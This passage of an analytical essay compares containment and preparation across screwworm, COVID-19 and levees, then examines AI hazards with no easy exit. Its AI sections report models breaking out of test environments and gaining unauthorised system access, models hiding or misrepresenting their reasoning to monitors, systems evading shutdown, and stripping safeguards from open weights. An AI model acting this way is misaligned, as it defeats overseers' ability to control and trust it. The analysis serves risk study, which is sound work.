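No government has published an explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) lists the factors USDA has suggested, including a cattle population in Darién that doubled between 2006 and 2022, ranchers who did not know how to care for wounds, and poorer supplies for the fly factory. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) adds that monitoring declined during the coronavirus pandemic.

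Cattle smuggling is another suspected cause. Keatts, Guerra and colleagues, in *Screwworm re-emergence, illegal cattle movements, and emerging risks to wildlife*, point out that the fly skipped over neighbouring districts as it moved north, which looks more like transport by truck than insects spreading on their own. This is fairly good evidence that smuggling sped up the spread, but weaker evidence that it caused the breach. Paul Kaiser, a retired geneticist who helped to run two of the fly factories, told FactCheck.org, for *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026), that the barrier had held even though smugglers had brought infested animals into Darién every year.

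Kaiser and another entomologist, David Taylor, suspect that the sterile flies had become less effective. By 2022 the factory had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, although entomologists say it should replace a strain at least every eight years. Flies adapted to factory life may be poor at competing for wild mates, and the factory had no direct way to test this. Taylor stresses that this is only a suspicion. If they are right, the barrier weakened even though planes were dropping the planned number of flies each week, and the weekly production figures would not have shown the problem.

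#### What had happened behind the barrier

The United States ran a fly factory in Texas from 1962 to 1982. A second, in southern Mexico, closed in 2012, leaving one plant for all of North and Central America. Joseph Annelli, a former head of emergency programmes in USDA's veterinary services, told FactCheck.org that the closure reflected several governments' view that the fly was under control and spare capacity was no longer necessary. "People don't even know about screwworm anymore," he said. Administrations of both parties cut the government's veterinary workforce. In 2018 a researcher tested an all-male strain that would have made each batch of flies much more effective, but the commission decided against mass-producing it.

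Closing the Mexican plant saved at most about $8 million a year. APHIS spent about $28 million a year before 2012, for part of that time on two plants, and about $20 million a year afterwards. Between late 2023 and May 2026, USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money, including $726 million for a new plant in Texas. If a second plant would have prevented the whole emergency, spending $8 million a year to keep it open was worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a breach was above 0.8 percent. Assuming full prevention is generous, because a second plant breeding the same weakened strain would not have helped much, but the threshold is very low.

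Surveillance mattered less to the outbreak than politicians have suggested. The fly was already in Mexico when the Trump administration cancelled grants, early in 2025, that funded the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's monitoring of animal diseases in Central America. Democrats have blamed these cuts for the outbreak. Taylor thinks the fly's arrival in the United States became inevitable once it reached Nicaragua, because there were too few sterile flies to stop it, and that better surveillance would only have tracked it more closely. Earlier surveillance, in Darién in 2022, might have helped much more.

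The American government had some time to prepare. When the Texas calf tested positive, USDA's Dudley Hoskins said in APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* that models had predicted the fly would arrive in 2025 and that the government's efforts had delayed it. Officials started discussing a Texas factory in November 2024 and signed the construction contract in March 2026, three months before the calf tested positive. The plant should open in April 2027. According to Reuters, an adviser to the agriculture secretary told a university board that finishing about six months sooner had cost "only $250 million more". That amount would have paid for the old barrier for twelve years.

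Panama and Mexico now make about 150 million flies a week by Reuters' count, or 200 million by Texas Public Radio's. Experts recommend 500 million. All the flies go to northern Mexico and the United States, so southern Mexico and Central America have to rely on watching for cases and treating them. If the Texas plant reaches its planned 300 million and the other two run at full capacity, the total will be 460 to 500 million, at or just below the recommended number. Some experts think pushing the fly back to Panama could still take a decade.

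### COVID-19 in New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China

The screwworm record has no comparison case because there was only one barrier, but COVID-19 provides several. New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China all closed their borders, quarantined arrivals and ended most of the outbreaks that still occurred. All three eventually lost control of the virus because the Omicron variant was too contagious for those methods. By then, they differed greatly in the share of old people who had been vaccinated.

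New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had no known active cases by June. Its vaccination campaign started slowly, and only about a fifth of the population had received both doses when the Delta variant arrived in August 2021. The government locked down Auckland, the largest city, for more than three months. This failed to eliminate Delta but kept the outbreak small while people were getting vaccinated. In October the government gave up on elimination and promised to replace lockdowns with lighter rules once 90 percent of eligible people in every health district had received two doses. By mid-December 90 percent of people aged 12 and over nationally had received both doses, and only a few percent of people over 80 remained unvaccinated. Fewer than 60 people had died of COVID-19 by the time Omicron began to spread the following month.

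Hong Kong had also kept deaths very low, at 213 before its Omicron wave. It had offered free vaccines since February 2021, and that May officials warned that they might have to throw some away because they had so many. Yet at the start of 2022, fewer than a third of people aged 80 and over had received a dose. The wave killed about 9,000 people in a city of 7.4 million within a few months, and in March Hong Kong's daily death rate was among the highest any place had recorded in the pandemic. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim, Leung and colleagues, 2022) examined the first 5,906 deaths. It found that 96 percent were people aged 60 and over, about 70 percent of whom were unvaccinated. New Zealand had less than half as many COVID-19 deaths per head in all of 2022 as Hong Kong had in that wave.

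Mainland China had almost a year to learn from this. In late November 2022, about 66 percent of its people aged 80 and over had received a full initial course, and 40 percent had also received a booster. The booster figure is probably more relevant because China relied mainly on vaccines made from inactivated virus, which were less protective after two doses. McMenamin and colleagues (2022), who studied Hong Kong's wave, found that two doses of Sinovac's inactivated vaccine prevented about 70 percent of severe and fatal cases in people over 60, against nearly 90 percent for two doses of the BioNTech vaccine. Three doses of either prevented about 98 percent. So China had a vaccine that could protect the old, but most people over 80 had not had a third dose when the government dropped nearly all its controls on 7 December.

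#### How many people died

Counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on who gets tested and how doctors fill in death certificates, so researchers prefer excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. This measure avoids disputes over certificates, but the result depends on the expected number, which has to allow for a growing and ageing population.

Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, put the country's excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at around 1 percent of expected deaths or less, with a range that includes zero. Deaths fell below the expected number in 2020 and 2021, partly because the border controls also kept out influenza, and rose above it in 2022. In Hong Kong, deaths from all causes rose from about 51,000 in 2021 to more than 60,000 in 2022, roughly the increase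 implied by the official COVID-19 count.

The mainland figure is far less certain. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, a count that left out everyone who died at home. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, had no usable death registrations, so they used obituaries that three universities published for their staff and retirees, and extended the pattern to the rest of the country using internet searches for funeral-related words. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months, with a range from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Even the bottom of that range is more than ten times the official count, though retired professors are not typical of China's population and people may search for funeral homes out of anxiety.

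Taken at face value, the central estimate for the mainland is about 1.3 deaths per thousand people, close to Hong Kong's 1.2. The mainland had vaccinated far more of its oldest people than Hong Kong had, but it let the virus spread through the whole country in a few weeks in winter.

#### Why the old went unvaccinated

People may have seen no need for vaccines partly because containment worked so well. In 2021, a Hong Kong pensioner had to weigh a small risk of side effects against a tiny risk of catching the virus that month, and some doctors advised patients with chronic illnesses to wait. Vaccination of older people rose quickly once the wave had started, but by then it was too late for many of them.

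New Zealand's pensioners faced the same tiny risk but got vaccinated. Because early trials included few older volunteers, the government in mainland China at first offered its vaccines mainly to people aged 18 to 59, and many families took this to mean that the vaccines were dangerous for older people. The government also kept spending on containment. Guangdong, the most populous province, reported spending 71 billion yuan (about $10 billion) on COVID-19 measures in 2022, including mass testing.

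The most important difference seems to be that New Zealand tied the end of its lockdowns to a vaccination target. Every dose brought the end nearer, and people knew the virus was coming. Hong Kong and mainland China acted as if they could continue containment indefinitely, so they had no deadline for vaccinating old people.

### Building behind levees

Floods have a much longer record. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White argued that people are largely responsible for flood losses, even though floods themselves are natural. Congress had made flood control a federal task in 1936, and engineers were responding to nearly every flood by building a dam or a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. White listed other options, such as raising buildings, moving to higher ground, organising evacuations and buying insurance, and complained that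 planners hardly considered them. In 1958 White and colleagues looked at 17 American cities and found that building on flood plains had mostly continued, including in places with new federal protection.

Researchers now call this the levee effect. A levee stops the small floods that used to remind people of the danger, so they build more behind it and prepare less. When a rare flood overtops the levee, it destroys much more as a result.

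After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Congress authorised higher levees around New Orleans. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that 79 percent of the benefits the Army's engineers claimed for the project were to come from new development on the land it would protect. People who built behind the levees were therefore doing what the government expected, and it had counted that development as the main reason for the project. Katrina broke through the levees in 2005 and killed more than a thousand people.

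Growth in a single city is weak evidence of the levee effect, because cities grow for many reasons and engineers tend to put levees where growth is likely. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, compared flood plains across the United States before and after their levees were built. After construction, urban land spread about 62 percent faster behind the levees and about 29 percent faster in the surrounding counties. The difference between these figures is a better measure of the levee effect than the 62 percent alone, although it may still include some growth that would have happened without the levees. The study also found that the effect can reverse, which it connects with rules on building in flood plains.

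Levees are usually still worthwhile despite the levee effect. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the value of the property behind it then doubles. The expected loss still falls by 60 percent, and the property would have to grow fivefold in value to cancel the benefit. The worst case does get worse, because a flood would now do twice as much damage.

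Federal rules have made this somewhat worse. Most buyers with a mortgage in a high-risk flood zone must have flood insurance, but those behind a levee that the government accepts as adequate are exempt, so they can go without the one form of preparation that would pay to rebuild their houses.

### Does containment make people neglect preparation?

This evidence suggests that successful containment often weakens preparation, but it doesn't have to. Governments closed a reserve fly factory because the barrier was holding, and Annelli's account of their reasoning is about as direct as such evidence gets. Older people in Hong Kong put off a free vaccine. New Zealand and smallpox are counterexamples. The United States has had no case of smallpox since 1949 but still keeps enough vaccine for its entire population.

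With both the stockpile and New Zealand's campaign, a government decided how much preparation it wanted instead of relying on people's sense of danger, which was bound to fade. Where preparation depends on millions of separate decisions by ranchers, pensioners or home buyers, successful containment removes the experience that would prompt them to act, whereas an official with a budget can at least be required to consider the figures.

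In the screwworm case, people also neglected the containment itself. Nobody replaced the strain of flies on schedule or paid for a better one. When a barrier has held for sixteen years, people can easily assume it needs no improvement. That assumption may be a bigger danger than the loss of reserves, because it makes a leak more likely as well as more harmful.

Even so, the barrier was almost certainly worth the money. It cost APHIS roughly $400 million from 2006 to 2022. If it saved only a tenth of what the agency estimates, that is still more than $3 billion, not counting the present outbreak. The case against relying on containment is therefore mainly a case for spending a little more to prepare for its failure.

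It is hard to say how far these findings apply to other hazards. The cases are not a random sample, and Reuters has little reason to investigate when a barrier holds and a well-kept reserve goes unused. A fair test would need a list of contained hazards compiled without knowing how each one turned out. Also, none of the three hazards can plan, whereas a thief or a hostile state could have waited until the Mexican plant closed or Hong Kong left its pensioners unprotected.

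### Does preparation weaken the will to contain?

This worry has lasted longest in arguments about climate change. Cutting emissions is the closest equivalent to containment because it limits the hazard. Adaptation, such as building sea walls and planting drought-tolerant crops, is preparation. Al Gore's *Earth in the Balance* (1992) called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a kind of laziness. For years many campaigners avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it would sound like permission to keep polluting.

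Psychologists have tested whether learning about adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions, as campaigners feared, by giving some people material about adaptation and then asking everyone how much they support cuts. In *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found that the material increased support. One likely reason is that thinking about a sea wall for one's own town makes the rising sea seem real. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found little sign that such learning lowered support. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) found in four countries that neither strategy undermined the other.

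Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) measured what people spent, which is useful because saying that one supports a policy costs nothing. They told some Germans about a proposal to cool the planet without reducing emissions, by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. They then let participants spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about the spraying spent more than those who had not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

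The experiments make it fairly unlikely that merely hearing about preparation reduces public support for containment. They are much weaker evidence about what happens over ten years or inside a government. Reading a page about sea walls is different from paying for one or living behind it. The fear was also partly that companies and politicians would use adaptation as an excuse, which a survey of ordinary people cannot detect.

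In these cases, the economic and social harm caused by containment did more to weaken it than preparation did. The American government shut its border to Mexican cattle in November 2024, reopened it in February 2025 and shut it again in May. It began reopening the border in August 2026, and has refused to close it again although Mexico still has more than 1,500 active cases. The government was not well prepared when the reopening began, as its fly factory was unfinished. But American herds were near historic lows, beef prices were at a record, and feedlots and meat packers wanted the cattle. China dropped its controls in December 2022, when most people over 80 still lacked a booster, because a year of lockdowns had damaged the economy and set off street protests.

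New Zealand is the only case here in which preparation led a government to give up containment, and the government had planned to do so once enough people were vaccinated. Weakening containment in this way is a problem only if people overestimate how well prepared they are.

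## Which situations in AI development and deployment offer no easy exit?

The screwworm and the coronavirus were already spreading when people began trying to contain them. A newly trained AI model, by contrast, normally exists only on computers its developer controls, and the developer could delete it. So when an AI hazard has no exit, there usually was one earlier, and people can often say when it was lost.

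A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the weights can be copied like any other file. Removing a model in the strict sense means eliminating every copy and the ability to train another like it. Six situations make this difficult or impossible.

### Weights published for download

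Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Publishing weights is beneficial because people can adapt the model to a minority language, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company, and outside researchers can look for flaws the developer missed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that open-weight releases are irreversible because there is no way to withdraw all the existing copies. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops many casual users from finding them, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. A model stored on a disk also gives no sign that it is there, unlike smallpox, which causes visible symptoms.

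The developer also loses the ability to repair the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but users of an open-weight model must choose to install the fix. They can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Most people lack the skill to do this, but in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else to download. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most skilled users, and current ones generally don't. For example, researchers have trained models to "forget" dangerous knowledge, but others have restored it with further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

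A developer can no longer withdraw an open-weight model once somebody who intends to keep a copy has downloaded it, which for a popular model probably happens within minutes. The most durable protection comes from decisions made long before release. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it and users have nothing to reactivate. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information in a document.

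#### Making release depend on resilience

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, wrote the November 2026 framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. It describes release as one-directional, since a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It asks developers to consider four things before they publish:

- where and how people will use the model
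- who might misuse it
- what it can do, measured by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after removing the safeguards
- how resilient the receiving society is

The first three factors determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release is unacceptable if the risk exceeds what the society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in two years, once software companies have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Developers have no formula for this, so they have to judge the four factors together and classify the model as green, yellow or red. They can publish a green model in full, but only if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, and a red one should stay unpublished. If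 a model turns out to be red after publication, only others, such as hosting sites and the owners of vulnerable systems, can still respond.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, and then customers could use it through Z.AI's servers. The company published the weights last, which was the only step it could not reverse.

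Tying release to resilience makes sense, but published weights reach more than one society. People in a country with excellent cyber defences and in a country with hardly any can download the same files on the same day, and an attacker in either can use them against the other. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the least prepared country that the model could harm, which would make the test much stricter than it looks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release seemed acceptable.

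Z.AI has a commercial interest in publishing models, so it has some reason to favour lenient limits. The framework is strict in one respect, since it would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It is less convincing when it omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That may describe the evidence fairly, but a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that it cannot see.

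This also depends on other developers making similar decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

### Stolen weights and copied methods

A developer that never publishes its model weights can still have them stolen. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the thief would want to hide the theft and the company might too. They also report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply chain would probably take years. A theft could do more damage than an open release, because closed models are more capable on average and the thief could remove their safeguards.

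Unlike published weights, stolen weights may be in only one place at first. If a criminal gang took them and the police seized its servers within days, this could count as removal. The police would have to know about the theft, find the servers, have the power to seize them and be sure the gang had not passed on a copy. If the thief were a foreign government that wanted to keep the weights, the police would almost certainly fail. Such a government would have good reasons to guard its copy closely, so the hazard might remain fairly well contained, although the thief would still have the weights.

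If a model is stolen, deleting the original would do little good. The thief would still have a copy, and the developer would lose the easiest way to find out what the stolen model can do.

Methods are even harder to recover than weights, and they can spread without theft because researchers publish them, discuss them and take them to new jobs. A rival can also use distillation, training one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. A company that sells access to its model therefore also sells material for copying it. The company can block a customer who asks suspiciously many questions, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

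Removing a method would require everyone who knows it to forget it. The unwritten skills behind nuclear weapons might fade with disuse, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, but AI developers use theirs every day. Once a method has spread, it is more realistic to limit access to something else people need in order to use it, such as the specialised chips used to train large models.

### A system running outside its developer's control

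After a model is stolen, some person or government still decides what it does. Loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. These were failures of containment, but not loss of control. The companies could stop the tests, which suggests that the models were still running on machines they controlled.

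Shutting down an AI system is no longer an easy exit once the system is running on computers that nobody has identified or can switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives several reasons why an off switch may not be enough: the system may be spread over many machines, people may fail to notice that anything is wrong, or they may depend on the system too much to shut it down. The largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, so they can run in fewer places than an ordinary computer virus, which helps defenders. People could still try to find the copies and cut off their computing power, though nobody knows how well this would work against a system that was trying to avoid it.

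### Institutions that can no longer work without AI

An institution may know how to shut off an AI system but depend on it too much to do so. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions, even though no system has escaped.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to civilisation as a whole. On its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and readers. If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and one that keeps them may lose to competitors that don't. People then have less influence over institutions that no longer need them.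 For example, a government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits has less reason to care what wage earners think.

These losses can reinforce each other. People with less money have less political influence, and a culture produced mostly by AI could make giving up more power seem sensible to them. People may end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes from Kulveit's paper. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

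Competition could make it hard for any one institution to refuse to adopt AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. Armed forces face stronger competitive pressure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), failing to adopt a superior AI system can look irresponsible to national security leaders, even though the resulting operations may be too complex for anyone to oversee.

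#### Would people let it happen?

The main objection is that people would notice and respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on AI that does not do what people want or on a small group taking power from everyone else. Both dangers are familiar, and neither is especially gradual. If AI systems serve their owners, the owners can ask them how to keep their influence, and can change course as problems appear. The critique adds that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is trustworthy, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

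In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. People have often organised against changes that threatened them, yet in Kulveit's scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

Defenders of the scenario reply that AI systems may serve institutions instead of the people formally in charge of them. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This comparison helps both sides, because Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it, as the critics would predict, but lost.

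The objection is therefore strong against the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but weaker against the claim that they could not recover afterwards. Resistance works best against an institution that still needs the people resisting, so a strike does little to threaten an employer who has already automated the work.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) expresses this point as a formal condition. In its model, an AI's own interests protect people only while the AI would lose more by doing without them and fighting them than it would gain by taking the resources they need. Suppose people need 5 percent of all resources, and an AI would lose 4 percent of what it has by doing without them and another 3 percent by fighting them. It would lose 7 percent to gain 5, so it is better off leaving them alone. If automation reduces the loss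 from doing without people to 1 percent, the AI would lose only 4 percent in total and would benefit from taking their share. The paper compares this to *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, the part that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring another way to do what the mitochondrion had done.

The model assumes that the AI wants what people have, which a well-designed AI might not. Under the model, laws could also protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage. That would be a large exception, but it is not obvious who could enforce those laws.

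For a single institution, removing AI means going back to doing the work without it. This gets gradually harder as experienced staff retire, the institution stops training new ones, and its workload grows to a size that only AI can handle. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and can still revise the arrangement. A hospital, for example, can test whether it meets these conditions by running without its AI systems for a few days each year. It will learn roughly how well it can still work without them, and the practice will help it keep that ability.

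#### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can come to depend on a single product within months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Some customers relied on the model for work, and others had become fond of it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that 27 percent expressed emotional attachment and about 6 percent expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Many users also objected to the way OpenAI had made the decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger set of posts and found that 6,691 of them, or 29 percent, invoked users' rights or the legitimacy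 of the change.

OpenAI tried again six months later and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had used the complaints to give newer models more warmth and more support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users' attempts to recreate the model.

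The case is encouraging in one way, because OpenAI was able to withdraw a model that many people loved after preparing a replacement and giving them time. But the model was outdated, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to drop it. Withdrawing a model quickly because it had turned out to be dangerous would be harder, since there might be no replacement and no time to wait six months. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult, and concludes that regulators should act before attachment becomes widespread.

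OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface, so withdrawing the model from ChatGPT did not remove it entirely. Almost everyone who gave up GPT-4o in ChatGPT moved to another AI model, so the case is weak evidence about whether people could give up AI itself.

### A dangerous model that stays in use

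A developer may decide that a new model is too dangerous to release but too useful to delete. If no copy has leaked, removing the hazard should be about as easy as it ever gets.

Employees at two leading AI companies say they are close to a situation with no easy exit. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some employees think researchers can fix the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal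 use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had also delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The article relies on anonymous sources and does not say how many employees share these fears, but neither company disputed the sources' account in the replies quoted.

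Anthropic is right that internal use is not safe in itself. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in that exposed employees of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to one of these unreleased models.

Developers can also come to depend on models they use internally. In August 2026 Anthropic said its staff "heavily" used an unreleased system called Model 2, along with its Mythos 5 model, to write code, carry out long tasks and generate data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so it was not holding the model back because of its dangers. But Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered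 improvements in its models' abilities.

This kind of use makes a model harder to get rid of, even if no copy ever leaves the company. The code the model writes becomes part of the company's software, and the data it generates may help train its successors. If the model had an unnoticed flaw, deleting the model would not remove whatever it had already passed on. The best time to delete a dangerous model is therefore before it starts work, but that is also when people know least about it.

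#### Is deletion still an exit if others can build the same thing?

Whether deleting a model removes a hazard depends on the hazard. Part of the danger may be specific to that model, such as a tendency to deceive the people monitoring it, which an equally capable model from another developer might not have. Another danger is that thieves could steal the model's weights. Deletion removes both dangers completely if the company has every copy and the model has not yet shaped other systems.

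Deleting a model does not remove a capability that any sufficiently advanced model could have, such as finding weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid. If the nearest rival is six months behind, deletion delays that capability by six months at most. The developer's staff still know how they built the model and could probably train another sooner. As with the laboratory virus, the delay is most valuable if people use it to prepare.

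Some would prefer to keep the model to study it and build defences against the similar models that rivals will soon have. This resembles the case for keeping the smallpox stocks and faces the same objection, that whatever is stored can leak. A middle course would be to stop using the model but keep an encrypted copy offline for a few researchers. This would remove most of the risk from using it but leave some risk of theft. It seems reasonable if rivals are close behind, but the case for deletion would be much stronger if nobody else could build a similar model for years.

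Developers may not hold back for long. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model, in which it had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and would at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. That may have been a sensible compromise, but it came within about three weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

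### The fear of falling behind

A company that wants to stop may continue because it expects its rivals to go on without it. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worried that even a careful company could eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners.

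A company or country can leave the AI race on its own, but it remains exposed to whatever its rivals build, and others may quickly take its place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute with the company over safety limits, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic lost a customer, but its refusal did not reduce the military's use of AI by much, if at all.

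The argument about less responsible competitors deserves some suspicion, because every company can make it, including the least responsible one. Acting on it also tends to strengthen it, since each company that speeds up gives the others more reason to do so. But it can be valid. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes over its customers and staff, the world could end up less safe.

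To end this pressure, every serious rival would have to stop or slow down, and each would need some way to check that the others had done so. That becomes harder as more companies and governments learn to build advanced models. An agreement could still make it possible by changing what rivals believe about each other, but nothing comparable could bring back model weights once they are published.

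### How the situations compare

The table separates stolen weights from copied methods, because the police might recover the first but not the second.

| Situation | What removal would require | When the exit closes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Deleting every downloaded copy | Somebody downloads a copy and keeps it | Taking the files off major sites, strengthening defences |
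| Stolen weights | Seizing every copy | The thief shares the weights or is beyond the reach of the law | Preparing for misuse, protecting the next model better |
| Copied methods | Making everyone who knows them forget | The methods spread beyond a small group | Limiting access to chips |
| A system outside its developer's control | Shutting down every running copy | It runs on machines nobody can identify or switch off | Searching for copies, cutting off computing power |
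| Institutions that depend on AI | Doing the work without AI | The necessary staff, skills and replacements are gone | Changing suppliers, slowly rebuilding skills |
| A dangerous model in internal use | Deleting it and keeping others from building an equivalent | It leaks or shapes later systems, or a rival can build one like it | Ending its use, deleting it to gain time |
| Fear of falling behind | Getting all serious rivals to stop, with checks | Rivals no longer trust each other to stop, though an agreement could reopen it | Acting more cautiously alone, negotiating |

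Being unable to leave one situation easily can make others harder to leave. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to keep using a model it doesn't trust. Meanwhile, thieves can steal the weights, the model may break out of a test, and staff come to rely on it. If a thief then publishes the weights, all the difficulties of an open release follow, even though the company never chose one.

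People also have much more choice about closing the early exits in this sequence than the later ones. Companies decide to publish weights, hospitals decide to let their staff's skills lapse, and developers decide to use a model that worries them. Theft and escape happen against the developer's wishes, but they can only happen after somebody has decided to train the model.

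## Can AI development be stopped before the hazard exists?

If nobody trains a dangerous model, there is nothing to contain and no release to prepare for. Some people who worry about AI therefore think it is too early to choose between containment and preparation. The systems they fear most are superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has announced one yet.

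One argument for refusing to build superintelligence is that stopping it is easier before it exists, when there are no copies to find and no hospitals or armies that depend on it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and might be impossible. Much of the hardware needed to build superintelligence may not exist yet either. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

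The argument doesn't require hostile AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned system, one that aims at what people intend, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #197* that it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence, because nobody has a good plan for living with even an aligned one.

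The best argument for halting AI development is probably that a government can lift a needless halt, while letting development continue could lead to a disaster that can't be reversed. But a halt could also do irreversible harm, because people might die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. Existing models, including those with published weights, would also remain after a halt, so some need for containment and preparation would too.

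### What a halt would need

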